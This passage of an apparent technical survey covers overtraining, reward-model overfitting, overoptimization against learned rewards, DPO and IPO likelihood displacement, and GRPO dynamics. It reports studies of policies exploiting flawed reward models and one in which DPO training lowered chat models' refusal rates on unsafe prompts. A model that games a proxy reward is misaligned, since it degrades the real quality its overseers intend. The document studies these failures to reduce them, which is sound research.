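The controlled runs by Springer and colleagues are inconclusive because their longer runs also lowered the learning rate over more steps. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) directly varied how much of training was spent lowering the learning rate, using a model with 60 million parameters. Lowering it over the last 20% of training gave the best pretraining loss, but lowering it over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best results after fine-tuning on code. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) kept the learning rate constant. Its models had slightly worse pretraining scores than models whose learning rate was lowered, but were often as good or better after fine-tuning.

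Watts and colleagues also pretrained models with SAM, which favors flat solutions. When models were fine-tuned on code to the same loss, their loss on the pretraining data rose by 0.1 if they had been pretrained with SAM and by 0.5 if they had been pretrained with AdamW. The advantage remained when they compared models with equal pretraining loss, so SAM wasn't simply having the effect of a shorter pretraining run. In a one-billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, training on 50 billion more with SAM reduced the damage from fine-tuning on mathematics by 31% and from 4-bit quantization by 40%.

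The harm from overtraining also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that moving gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss, or mixing in pretraining text throughout, reduces that harm.

Whether longer pretraining makes a model fragile varies between models. Springer and colleagues did not see overtraining in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable in small vision models but could make it less stable in OLMo and BERT, an older language model.

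## Reward models that already rank every training pair correctly

A reward model usually starts as a language model with a new final layer, which turns the features h of a prompt and response into one score, r = w·h. If A is the preferred response and B the rejected one, the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the score gap,

r_A − r_B = w·(h_A − h_B).

This is logistic regression with the feature difference h_A − h_B as its input. If an engineer freezes the features and trains only w, Soudry and colleagues' theorem applies directly, so late training lengthens w and turns it toward the max-margin direction for these differences. Engineers usually train the features too, so changes in h can also widen the reward gaps.

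### What a score gap of 8 does to a policy

Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A to B. The correct score gap is then log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, or about 1.1. But as *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* notes, training data typically contain only one comparison per pair. If that one label favors A, a flexible model can keep lowering the training loss by widening the gap, for example to 8.

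| Score gap | Loss on the one label | Expected loss over all annotators | Factor on the odds of A over B (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.288 | 0.562 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 2.000 | 2,981 |

The last column concerns the next stage, in which engineers train a policy, the language model that writes the responses, to earn high scores. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, write the usual objective as

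E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the model before this stage, and the KL coefficient β sets the cost of moving away from π_ref. For a single prompt, this equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution proportional to π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β). The best policy is therefore that distribution, which gives

π(A)/π(B) = (π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) · e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

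With β = 1, a reward gap of 8 multiplies the policy's odds of writing A rather than B by about 3,000. The correct factor is 3, because a quarter of annotators prefer B, but the policy almost stops writing it.

If training had multiplied every gap by the same factor, about 7.3, raising β to 7.3 would cancel the growth. The KL coefficient would then work like the temperature in temperature scaling. No single β can correct gaps that grew by different factors. Suppose a second pair also has a true gap of log 3, but the reward model widened it only to 2. The β that suits the first pair multiplies the second pair's odds by 1.3 instead of 3, and the β that suits the second multiplies the first pair's odds by 81.

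Some reward differences also have the wrong sign. Among many pairs with the same 75–25 split, about a quarter carry the minority's label. A model that fits every label ranks those pairs against the majority, and no choice of β reverses those rankings.

Scale matters less for best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number doesn't change which response scores highest.

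### Overfitting a reward model and overoptimizing a policy

Widening the gap from 1.1 to 8 is overfitting, an error in the reward model. Overoptimization against a reward model happens later, when the policy moves toward responses that the finished reward model scores too highly.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the second problem in 2022. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human annotators and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized against each proxy while tracking the gold score. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the original model. The gold score first rose and then fell, along the curves

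- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling,
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons generally gave higher gold scores.

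In these curves, d measures how far the policy has moved, not how long the reward model has trained, so they aren't evidence about late training even though they rise and fall like a validation curve. The labels were free of noise, since the response with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require annotators to disagree.

In the paper's one direct test of longer reward-model training, four epochs instead of one left the gold score unchanged, while one epoch on four times as much data improved it substantially. The test used consistent labels, so it can't show what happens with noisy ones, for which the correct gaps are moderate and a model can overshoot them.

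Changing the KL coefficient had much the same effect as stopping the policy's training earlier or later, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. If this holds more widely, uniform growth in the reward model's scores would move the policy farther along the same curve of gold score against distance, without lowering the curve. The paper warns that the result could be sensitive to the training settings.

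Independent noise in the scores can't explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings on average

Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of real improvement. With equal variances that is half a point. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never turn down, so some of the proxy's errors must be of another kind.

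Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a similar setup but flipped 25% of the labels to add noise. They trained five reward models for five epochs on the same data with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose one model gives a response a score of 8 and the other four give it 1, while all five give another response a score of 2. The averages are 2.4 and 2, so averaging picks the first response. The lowest scores are 1 and 2, so taking the lowest score picks the second response. Subtracting a multiple of the variance also picks the second if the multiple is large enough.

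With noisy labels, best-of-n sampling still led to overoptimization when Coste and colleagues averaged the reward models' scores, but not when they used either of the cautious methods. In reinforcement learning with a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a KL coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance a lot. With the cautious methods, 0.01 was enough and reduced performance very little. This fits the difference between even and uneven errors, because a larger KL coefficient limits how far the policy can move toward any response, good or bad, while disagreement between models helps to identify which scores are wrong.

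These results also limit what an engineer can learn from a reward model's validation loss. The 2022 experiments gave weak evidence that two proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of data. But an ensemble's five models have the same individual validation losses whether the system averages their scores or takes the lowest, and only averaging led to overoptimization. Validation loss is an average over ordinary responses, while optimization moves the policy toward unusual ones. So a low validation loss is a reason to prefer one reward model over another, but it can't show how hard an engineer can safely optimize against that model.

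### Feature vectors of unequal length

Hong and colleagues trace much of the overfitting in reward models to the lengths of their feature vectors. A score is the product of three factors,

r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

where ψ is the angle between w and h. In four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, ‖w‖ started near 1 and was still near 1 after training. The distance between the features of the preferred and rejected responses grew throughout, and it grew much more for some pairs than for others. If two responses have features in the same direction, the one with the longer vector gets the more extreme score, so this is a source of uneven growth.

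In Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, by contrast, the last layer's weights doubled in length. The difference may arise because Hong and colleagues trained for only about 400 steps at learning rates of a few millionths, so w could grow only a little. Their runs also lasted a single epoch, so the results show that gaps spread unevenly well before late training, but not how far they would eventually spread.

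Their remedy adds a penalty of λ times the square of the batch's average score to the Bradley-Terry loss. They trained on 51,200 pairs, with an existing reward model as the gold standard, and also tried three other losses. A hinge loss stops widening the score gap in a pair once it reaches a fixed size. A "boosted" loss adds terms that push preferred scores up and rejected scores down separately. A "normalized" loss divides each gap by √(r_A² + r_B²), so enlarging both scores by the same factor no longer lowers the loss. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The last three columns give Kendall's τ, the share of response pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely.

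| Loss | Accuracy on new responses to training prompts | τ, new prompts | τ, responses from new models | τ, both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 85.0% | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.587 |
| Hinge | 84.9% | 0.698 | 0.578 | 0.569 |
| Boosted | 84.5% | 0.686 | 0.560 | 0.556 |
| Normalized | 82.7% | 0.661 | 0.530 | 0.528 |
| Bradley-Terry with the penalty | 85.4% | 0.720 | 0.599 | 0.611 |

The boosted loss did worse than plain Bradley-Terry in all four models, as expected if extreme scores are harmful. But the hinge loss, which directly limits the gaps between scores, did no better overall than a loss that lets them grow without limit. The normalized loss, which also removes the incentive to scale up the scores, did worst in every model. Unlimited gaps therefore don't explain much of the error after one epoch.

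The penalty restricts shifts of all the scores together, which the Bradley-Terry loss ignores, but it doesn't directly limit the gaps between preferred and rejected scores. Hong and colleagues describe it as limiting extreme scores, but its derivative with respect to each score is proportional to the batch average, so it pushes every score in the batch by the same amount. Raising a preferred score by 8 and lowering the rejected one by 8 leaves the penalty unchanged. The feature lengths did become less spread out with the penalty, but the formula alone doesn't explain why.

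On RM-Bench, a test that includes hard pairs in which the worse response is longer and better formatted, the penalty mostly shifted errors from hard pairs to easy ones. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the strongest version raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% and lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.0%. The penalty may still be worthwhile, because Hong and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts the quality of the resulting policy. When they trained a small policy against the 8-billion-parameter models, a milder penalty raised its length-adjusted win rate from 8.4% to 9.0% and made its responses 39% shorter.

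One of their results resembles neural collapse. They computed the effective rank of the features, roughly the number of directions in which the features vary appreciably. For a public reward model trained with plain Bradley-Terry loss, the effective rank was 23 on the training data and 34 on RM-Bench. For the model trained with the penalty, it was between 33 and 34 on both. The first model's features were more compressed on its training data than on new data, as Hui and colleagues found for image classifiers. The comparison involves only one model of each kind.

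### Pairs that look almost the same

Uneven growth can also begin with the size of the updates. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, point out that the gradient on the final layer has length

(1 − p) · ‖h_A − h_B‖,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct ranking. If a model is equally wrong about two pairs, the pair with more distant features gets the larger update. A refusal and a harmful answer have very different features, while two programs that differ by one bug have nearly identical ones. The model therefore learns least from the pairs that require the closest reading.

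NormBT divides each pair's loss by the distance between the two responses' features, then multiplies it by a running average of that distance. The reward models were trained for one epoch on 80,000 pairs and tested on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which the better response is known.

| Base model and training data | Average, Bradley-Terry | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, Bradley-Terry | Reasoning, NormBT |
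|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.3% | 73.6% | 75.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.2% | 77.0% | 71.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.6% | 80.1% | 77.5% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 80.3% | 81.5% | 67.1% | 74.6% |

With five random seeds and half as much data, the average gain was 1.5 points (standard error 0.6). The penalty from Hong and colleagues brought no gain in the one setting where Xie and colleagues tried it (72.23% against 72.25%). Label smoothing lowered the average, perhaps because it weakens updates that are already small.

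NormBT multiplies the loss by a positive number, so the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow and never reaches a minimum. Its effect should also fade in late training. When a gap m is large, the loss is close to e^−m, so multiplying it by a constant c is the same as shifting the gap by log c, which matters less as gaps grow. Very long training would also correct some of the imbalance without NormBT, because the pairs with the smallest gaps eventually dominate the gradient. But those pairs may include near-duplicates whose labels are close to random. Xie and colleagues warn that NormBT could amplify such noise, and long training carries the same risk.

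### Priors that make the best gap finite

A Bayesian reward model can stop the growth by starting from a prior belief about each comparison. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* treats the probability z that the preferred response wins as uncertain. The model outputs a distribution q over z, and the loss is

E_q[−log z] + λ KL(q ‖ p),

where p is the prior, uniform between 0 and 1 in the experiments. The first term alone would push z toward 1. With both terms, the minimum is at q proportional to p(z) z^(1/λ). This is the distribution that Bayes' rule would give after the preferred response had won 1/λ times and never lost. Its mean corresponds to a score gap of

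log(1 + 1/λ).

With λ = 0.1 the best gap is 2.4, a probability of 92%. With λ = 0.5 it is log 3, which happens to be right for the earlier example. But the formula doesn't take into account how much annotators agree, so a pair that splits them 55–45 has the same best gap as a pair on which they all agree, if each carries one label. The prior therefore limits confidence, much as label smoothing does, and the model can learn how much annotators disagree only from similar pairs with different labels.

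This reward model also reads example comparisons in its prompt and adapts its preferences to them. To test this, the researchers reversed a known share of the examples and measured how closely the model's answers matched that share. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.25 without the KL term, 0.14 with a fixed λ and 0.10 when λ shrank as the number of examples grew. This is good evidence that the KL term helps the model represent mixed preferences, but it doesn't show whether the model still works well after long training.

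A lower ceiling can give worse results. A small policy trained on mathematics with the reward model solved 53.8% of test problems when λ was 0.1 and 50.2% when it was 0.5. With an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, the policy solved 51.4%, though that reward model was larger and from another family.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) puts the prior on the features instead. The score is a sum of products of nonnegative factors, most of them close to zero. Each factor has a Gamma prior, so the penalty on a large factor grows roughly in proportion to its size. The benefit from widening a gap of m shrinks as e^−m, so beyond some point enlarging the factors adds more penalty than benefit.

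Duan and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for two epochs on 40,000 pairs. Accuracy rose from 68.8% with plain Bradley-Terry loss to 74.2% on held-out pairs, and from 64.5% to 72.5% on RewardBench. The advantage persisted when they flipped 10% to 40% of the training labels. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the correlation between a response's length and its score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. This suggests that much of the improvement came from ignoring superficial features, which would require correcting the direction of the weights. Smaller gaps alone couldn't do that.

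### When the best possible fit is wrong

Stopping earlier or collecting more labels helps only if the objective's optimum is the model the engineer wants. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it isn't. The model in the paper predicts outcomes instead of scoring responses. It reads a description of a robot about to push a cube and gives a probability to each of 12 outcomes, some of them hazardous. Before it was trained on comparisons, its hazard probabilities were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average.

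The researchers then trained it on comparisons from a truthful judge, who saw what had happened and picked whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to it. An outcome that never happens can win such comparisons. Suppose the cube ends up on the left or the right with equal probability, and never in the middle. The middle beats the left whenever the cube goes right, and beats the right whenever it goes left. Every pair therefore splits 50–50, and the Bradley-Terry optimum gives each outcome a probability of one third.

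In the experiment, training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred under the given conditions. Shi and colleagues had calculated before training that the objective's optimum put 37.9 points on such outcomes. The shift was already 33 points with 16 comparisons per condition, and it was 38 with unlimited feedback. Training on the same comparisons with a different loss, which took the judge's rule into account, left at most 1.4 points on these outcomes.

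More data only brought the model closer to the wrong answer, whereas it would normally reduce overfitting. The error also runs in a different direction from that of late training, where growing margins concentrate probability on one answer. Here the predictions became more spread out, with their entropy rising from 0.54 to about 1.4. The model still ranked conditions by risk about as well as before. With a safety threshold chosen before this training, it wrongly rejected about 13% of the pushes, up from 1.7%. Choosing a new threshold recovered nearly all the lost value, but it required the true outcome frequencies, which the comparisons were supposed to replace.

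## Policies trained directly on preference pairs

An engineer can also skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), dates from 2023. As with a separate reward model, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the preferred response A over the rejected response B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where β is the KL coefficient. Taking logarithms shows that the score gap is βh, where

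h = log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B)).

The log-ratio gap h measures how much training has raised the log-odds of A over B. Putting βh into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss, log(1 + e^(−βh)). The gap starts at zero, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. With β = 0.1, a loss of 0.01 requires a gap of about 46, which multiplies the odds of A over B by about 10^20.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that DPO is approximately logistic regression near the starting weights. The input for each pair is β times the difference between the gradients of log π(A) and log π(B). If some change in the weights separates all the pairs, Soudry and colleagues' theorem applies, and the direction of the total change approaches the max-margin direction. But the approximation holds only for small changes, and the theorem's limit is reached only as the change grows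 without bound, so the result is a better guide to the early direction of training than to its end point.

### One-sided labels and the KL coefficient

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the KL penalty stops constraining the policy when every label favors response A over response B. The Bradley-Terry model then requires an infinite score gap. Dividing that gap by the KL coefficient β still gives infinity, so the best policy gives B zero probability whatever the value of β.

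Labels can be one-sided by chance. If 80% of annotators prefer A, three annotators picked at random will all choose A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). If each pair has only one label, every pair looks one-sided.

The KL coefficient β still affects how fast B disappears. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives equations for a policy with two possible responses. Solving them for late training time t shows that π(B) shrinks as 1/t under ordinary cross-entropy on A, but as t^(−1/β) under DPO. With β = 0.1, training ten times longer divides π(B) by 10 under cross-entropy and by 10^10 under DPO.

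Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model offers some protection, because engineers normally regularize it and so keep its score gaps finite. DPO has no such stage. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one,

(h − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ is the KL coefficient. With τ = 0.1 the target gap is 5, which multiplies the odds of A over B by about 148. If the gap reaches 8, gradient descent reduces it. Disagreement also lowers the best gap: if 75% of many labels favor A, the minimum is at 2.5.

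In a test with three possible responses and consistent labels, DPO put almost all the probability on the top response at every τ. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large. This confirms the argument in a case simple enough to solve by hand, but the paper reports no experiments that trained a language model.

A finite target can also leave a ranking wrong. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's optimum adds the same amount, 1/(2τ), to the reference policy's log-odds for every pair. If the reference policy favors the rejected response B over the preferred response A by 7 in log-odds, then τ = 0.1 adds only 5 in A's favor. B stays ahead by 2, which makes it about 7 times as likely as A. DPO could reverse that ranking with enough training.

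### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Both losses depend only on the gap, so they can fall while A becomes less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The table gives an example with β = τ = 0.1.

| Policy | Preferred response | Rejected response | All other responses | Gap h | DPO loss | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
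| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.69 | 25 |
| Without displacement | 0.792 | 0.008 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| With displacement | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.16 |

The last two policies have the same loss, but one writes the preferred response 79% of the time and the other 10%. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) likewise criticizes IPO for limiting the ratio between the two responses but not how far each one's probability moves from the reference. Fitting a temperature before comparing validation losses, as Berta and colleagues recommend for classifiers, wouldn't distinguish the two policies, because their gaps remain equal after any rescaling.

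Razin and colleagues explain where the lost probability goes with the unconstrained-features model, which researchers also use to explain neural collapse. For a single-token answer, the log-probability of any other token z changes in proportion to

W_z · (W_A − W_B),

apart from a term that is the same for all those tokens. Here W is a token's weight vector in the last layer. If A and B have similar meanings, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remainder may point toward an unrelated or opposite token.

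For example, suppose the vectors are single numbers: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" increases the feature, because the difference between their vectors, −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5, is positive. If the feature rises by 0.5 and the token vectors stay fixed, the logits change by 0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −0.75 for "Never". The logit for "No" rises by 0.25 relative to "Never", as intended, but the logit for "Yes" rises by 1 relative to "No", four times as much.

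Razin and colleagues found this in real models. They first fine-tuned each model to give the preferred answers, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table shows averages over ten prompts.

| Model | Training preference | Probability of the preferred token, before and at its lowest | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
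|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96, 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85, 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99, 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65, 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99, 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98, 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two answers were opposites, the probability moved to harmless variants such as a lowercase "yes", but when they were near-synonyms, some of it moved to answers with a different meaning. IPO gave similar results, so displacement can also occur with a loss that has a finite minimum.

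The same problem can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two responses per unsafe prompt, marked refusals as preferred, and trained the models on these pairs with DPO. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on test prompts.

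To find the pairs responsible, the researchers scored each pair by

H_A · H_B − ‖H_A‖²,

where H_A and H_B are the sums of the model's feature vectors over the tokens of each response. A high score means that the responses look alike to the model. Training on the highest-scoring pairs lowered the probability of the preferred responses most, and training on the lowest-scoring ones raised it. Keeping only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length, prevented the drop in refusals. It also raised refusal rates more than adding ordinary cross-entropy on the preferred responses did. This is good evidence that the choice of pairs matters as much as the stopping time.

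However, a fall in the preferred response's probability isn't always harmful. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, note that engineers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first. These responses are then roughly samples from the reference policy, so the average of log(π/π_ref) over them is roughly minus a KL divergence. This average starts at zero and can only fall as the policy moves away from the reference. In their experiments, the policy's writing at first improved while the average fell.

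*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) found that a few tokens account for much of the drop in a response's log-probability. In a Llama 3.1 model trained with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in a response typically lost about 10. A response can therefore become far less likely even though most of its tokens are about as likely as before.

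### Protecting the preferred response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor f below 1, which weakens the push to lower that response's probability. They prove that one step of their method adds (1 − f)u₁ to the preferred response's log-probability and (1 − f)u₂ to a smoothed measure of ranking accuracy, relative to one step of DPO. The sign of u₁ depends on whether the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities point in similar directions. On test pairs, u₁ was positive 71% of the time and u₂ was negative 82% of the time, so the method usually makes the preferred response more probable than DPO does but ranks the pair somewhat less accurately.

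The table shows scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions graded by another model.

| Factor f | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

With f = 0.95, perplexity on the preferred test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the preferred responses were much more likely than under DPO. But the MT-Bench scores at that setting were no better than DPO's. Restoring the likelihood of the preferred responses is evidently not enough to make a policy write better responses.

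Im and colleagues instead penalize changes in the pair's total probability, by adding a multiple of

(log [(π(A) + π(B)) / (π_ref(A) + π_ref(B))])²

to the loss. In practice they use probabilities adjusted for response length. In the earlier example, this penalty is zero for the policy without displacement and 4.3 for the policy with it, so it separates two policies that DPO and IPO score equally. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, by more than 20% in relative terms, and general benchmark scores by more than 9%.

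### Quality can fall before the first epoch ends

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They compared DPO and IPO with SLiC, which uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − βh), and tried seven values of β for each. They then used GPT-4 to judge how often the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

As the policy moved away from the reference, its win rate first rose and then fell. These results also fit the curve d(a − b·log d), where d is again the square root of the KL divergence, which describes reinforcement learning against a separate reward model. The 1-billion-parameter model moved farthest from the reference, and its win rate fell almost immediately. When β was low, the 6.9-billion-parameter models typically did best after a quarter of an epoch and got worse with further training.

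This early decline came before the model had seen most of the pairs, so it isn't late training. Unlimited growth of the gap can't be the whole explanation either, because SLiC had a target gap of 1/β in these experiments and still overoptimized about as much as DPO. IPO had the same target but did better, and its largest model showed little or no overoptimization. One difference is that SLiC's gradient is zero once a pair passes the target, while IPO's pulls the gap back toward it.

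A finite target can also be too distant to constrain the policy. With β = 0.01, 1/β is 100, so the policy can move very far from the reference before the loss penalizes further movement. Even at the target, the loss doesn't determine how much probability goes to responses outside the pair. In a small artificial task with one preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

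### Several epochs and the choice of checkpoint

Later experiments extended training to several epochs. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same kind of summaries. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summary to the original model's.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
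|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch of DPO, 99.63% continued to become less likely in every later epoch. Likelihood can also fall after an early rise. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the preferred response's log-ratio under DPO rose briefly and then fell steadily.

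χPO adds a second penalty on distance from the reference. SquaredPO, Pipano and colleagues' own method, replaces each log-ratio log u in the DPO loss with (log u)/u, where u = π/π_ref. With β = 0.01, cutting the rejected response to a hundredth of its original probability, with the preferred one unchanged, lowers the SquaredPO loss to 0.01. Under DPO the same change leaves the loss at 0.67. SquaredPO's gradient therefore fades after a much smaller change in the policy, and a fall in the preferred response's probability costs more.

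SquaredPO has no finite minimum, so a loss does not need one to withstand four epochs of training. The extra training did no harm but brought no clear improvement, since SquaredPO's win rate stayed close to 50%. The win rates come from one model and one dataset, with settings chosen for DPO.

Researchers are still developing losses with a finite target. *ξ-DPO* (2026) uses a squared loss on the relative gap between two scores, so the pairs (−1, −3) and (−10, −30) count as equally well separated. It also reduces the influence of pairs that have passed the target.

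In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained several models on a broader set of instructions. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped, so the safe number of epochs differs between setups. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best checkpoint. Rafailov and colleagues had also found almost no relationship between a checkpoint's DPO loss and its win rate. It is better to decide when to stop by having people or a separate model judge responses from each checkpoint.

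Barla and colleagues' alternative, PEPO, trains two or three policies on separate parts of the data and favors responses that have a reasonably high probability under all of them. This resembles the cautious reward-model ensembles of Coste and colleagues. At each method's best epoch, PEPO beat the starting Llama model 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with added cross-entropy. Its win rate leveled off instead of dropping. However, PEPO needs more computation to generate each response.

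DPO and related methods are still used for post-training, according to Im and colleagues, and the 2026 papers use DPO as their main baseline. A common research recipe keeps training short, which limits the damage. Yang and colleagues, for example, mainly followed an existing setup, with one epoch of fine-tuning on good responses followed by one epoch of preference training at a learning rate of 6 × 10^−7.

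## Reinforcement learning after the reward has stopped rising

Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning trains the policy on new responses that it writes itself. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks an answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. This avoids overoptimization against a learned reward model, but training still pushes the policy toward higher confidence.

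If the policy solves a problem with probability p, its expected reward on that problem is p, which can't exceed 1. Suppose one logit z controls p, so that p = 1/(1 + e^−z). Raising z increases the expected reward at a rate of p(1 − p). The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to z has size 1 − p.

| Success probability p | Gradient of cross-entropy | Gradient of expected reward | Average update with groups of eight (explained below) |
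|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.026 |

On problems that the model gets wrong, the cross-entropy gradient is largest, but the expected-reward gradient is very small because the policy rarely produces a correct answer. When p is close to 1, the two gradients are almost equal. The logits therefore have no finite optimum even though the reward is capped, and exact gradient ascent would keep increasing z roughly as log t.

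### The advantage in a group of eight answers

In practice, the policy has to estimate this gradient from a few sampled answers. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, samples several answers to each problem and gives each one an advantage,

A = (r − r̄)/σ,

where r is the answer's reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

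If seven of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and each success gets 0.38. If four are correct, each failure gets −1 and each success gets 1. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero.

Dividing by σ gives rare failures more weight. When p is close to 1, the average update from groups of G answers is about √(G − 1) · (1 − p), which for G = 8 is 2.65 times the gradient of expected reward. The update still shrinks in proportion to the failure rate. It is also intermittent, because at p = 0.99 about 92% of groups of 8 contain no failure and give no reward signal.

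The policy can still change on those problems. Many GRPO runs keep the KL penalty, and some add an entropy bonus, which favors spreading probability over more tokens. Updates from other problems also change the same weights.

### Why common answers crowd out rare ones

A problem usually has many correct solutions, and a correctness reward treats them all alike. Suppose the policy writes correct solution A with probability 0.6, correct solution B with probability 0.3 and a wrong one with probability 0.1. If each has its own logit, the gradient of the expected reward on the logit of response i is

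π_i (r_i − p),

where π_i is the probability of the response and p = 0.9 is the total chance of success. A's logit rises by 0.06, B's by 0.03, and the wrong answer's falls by 0.09, all times the step size. A pulls further ahead of B, although both are correct.

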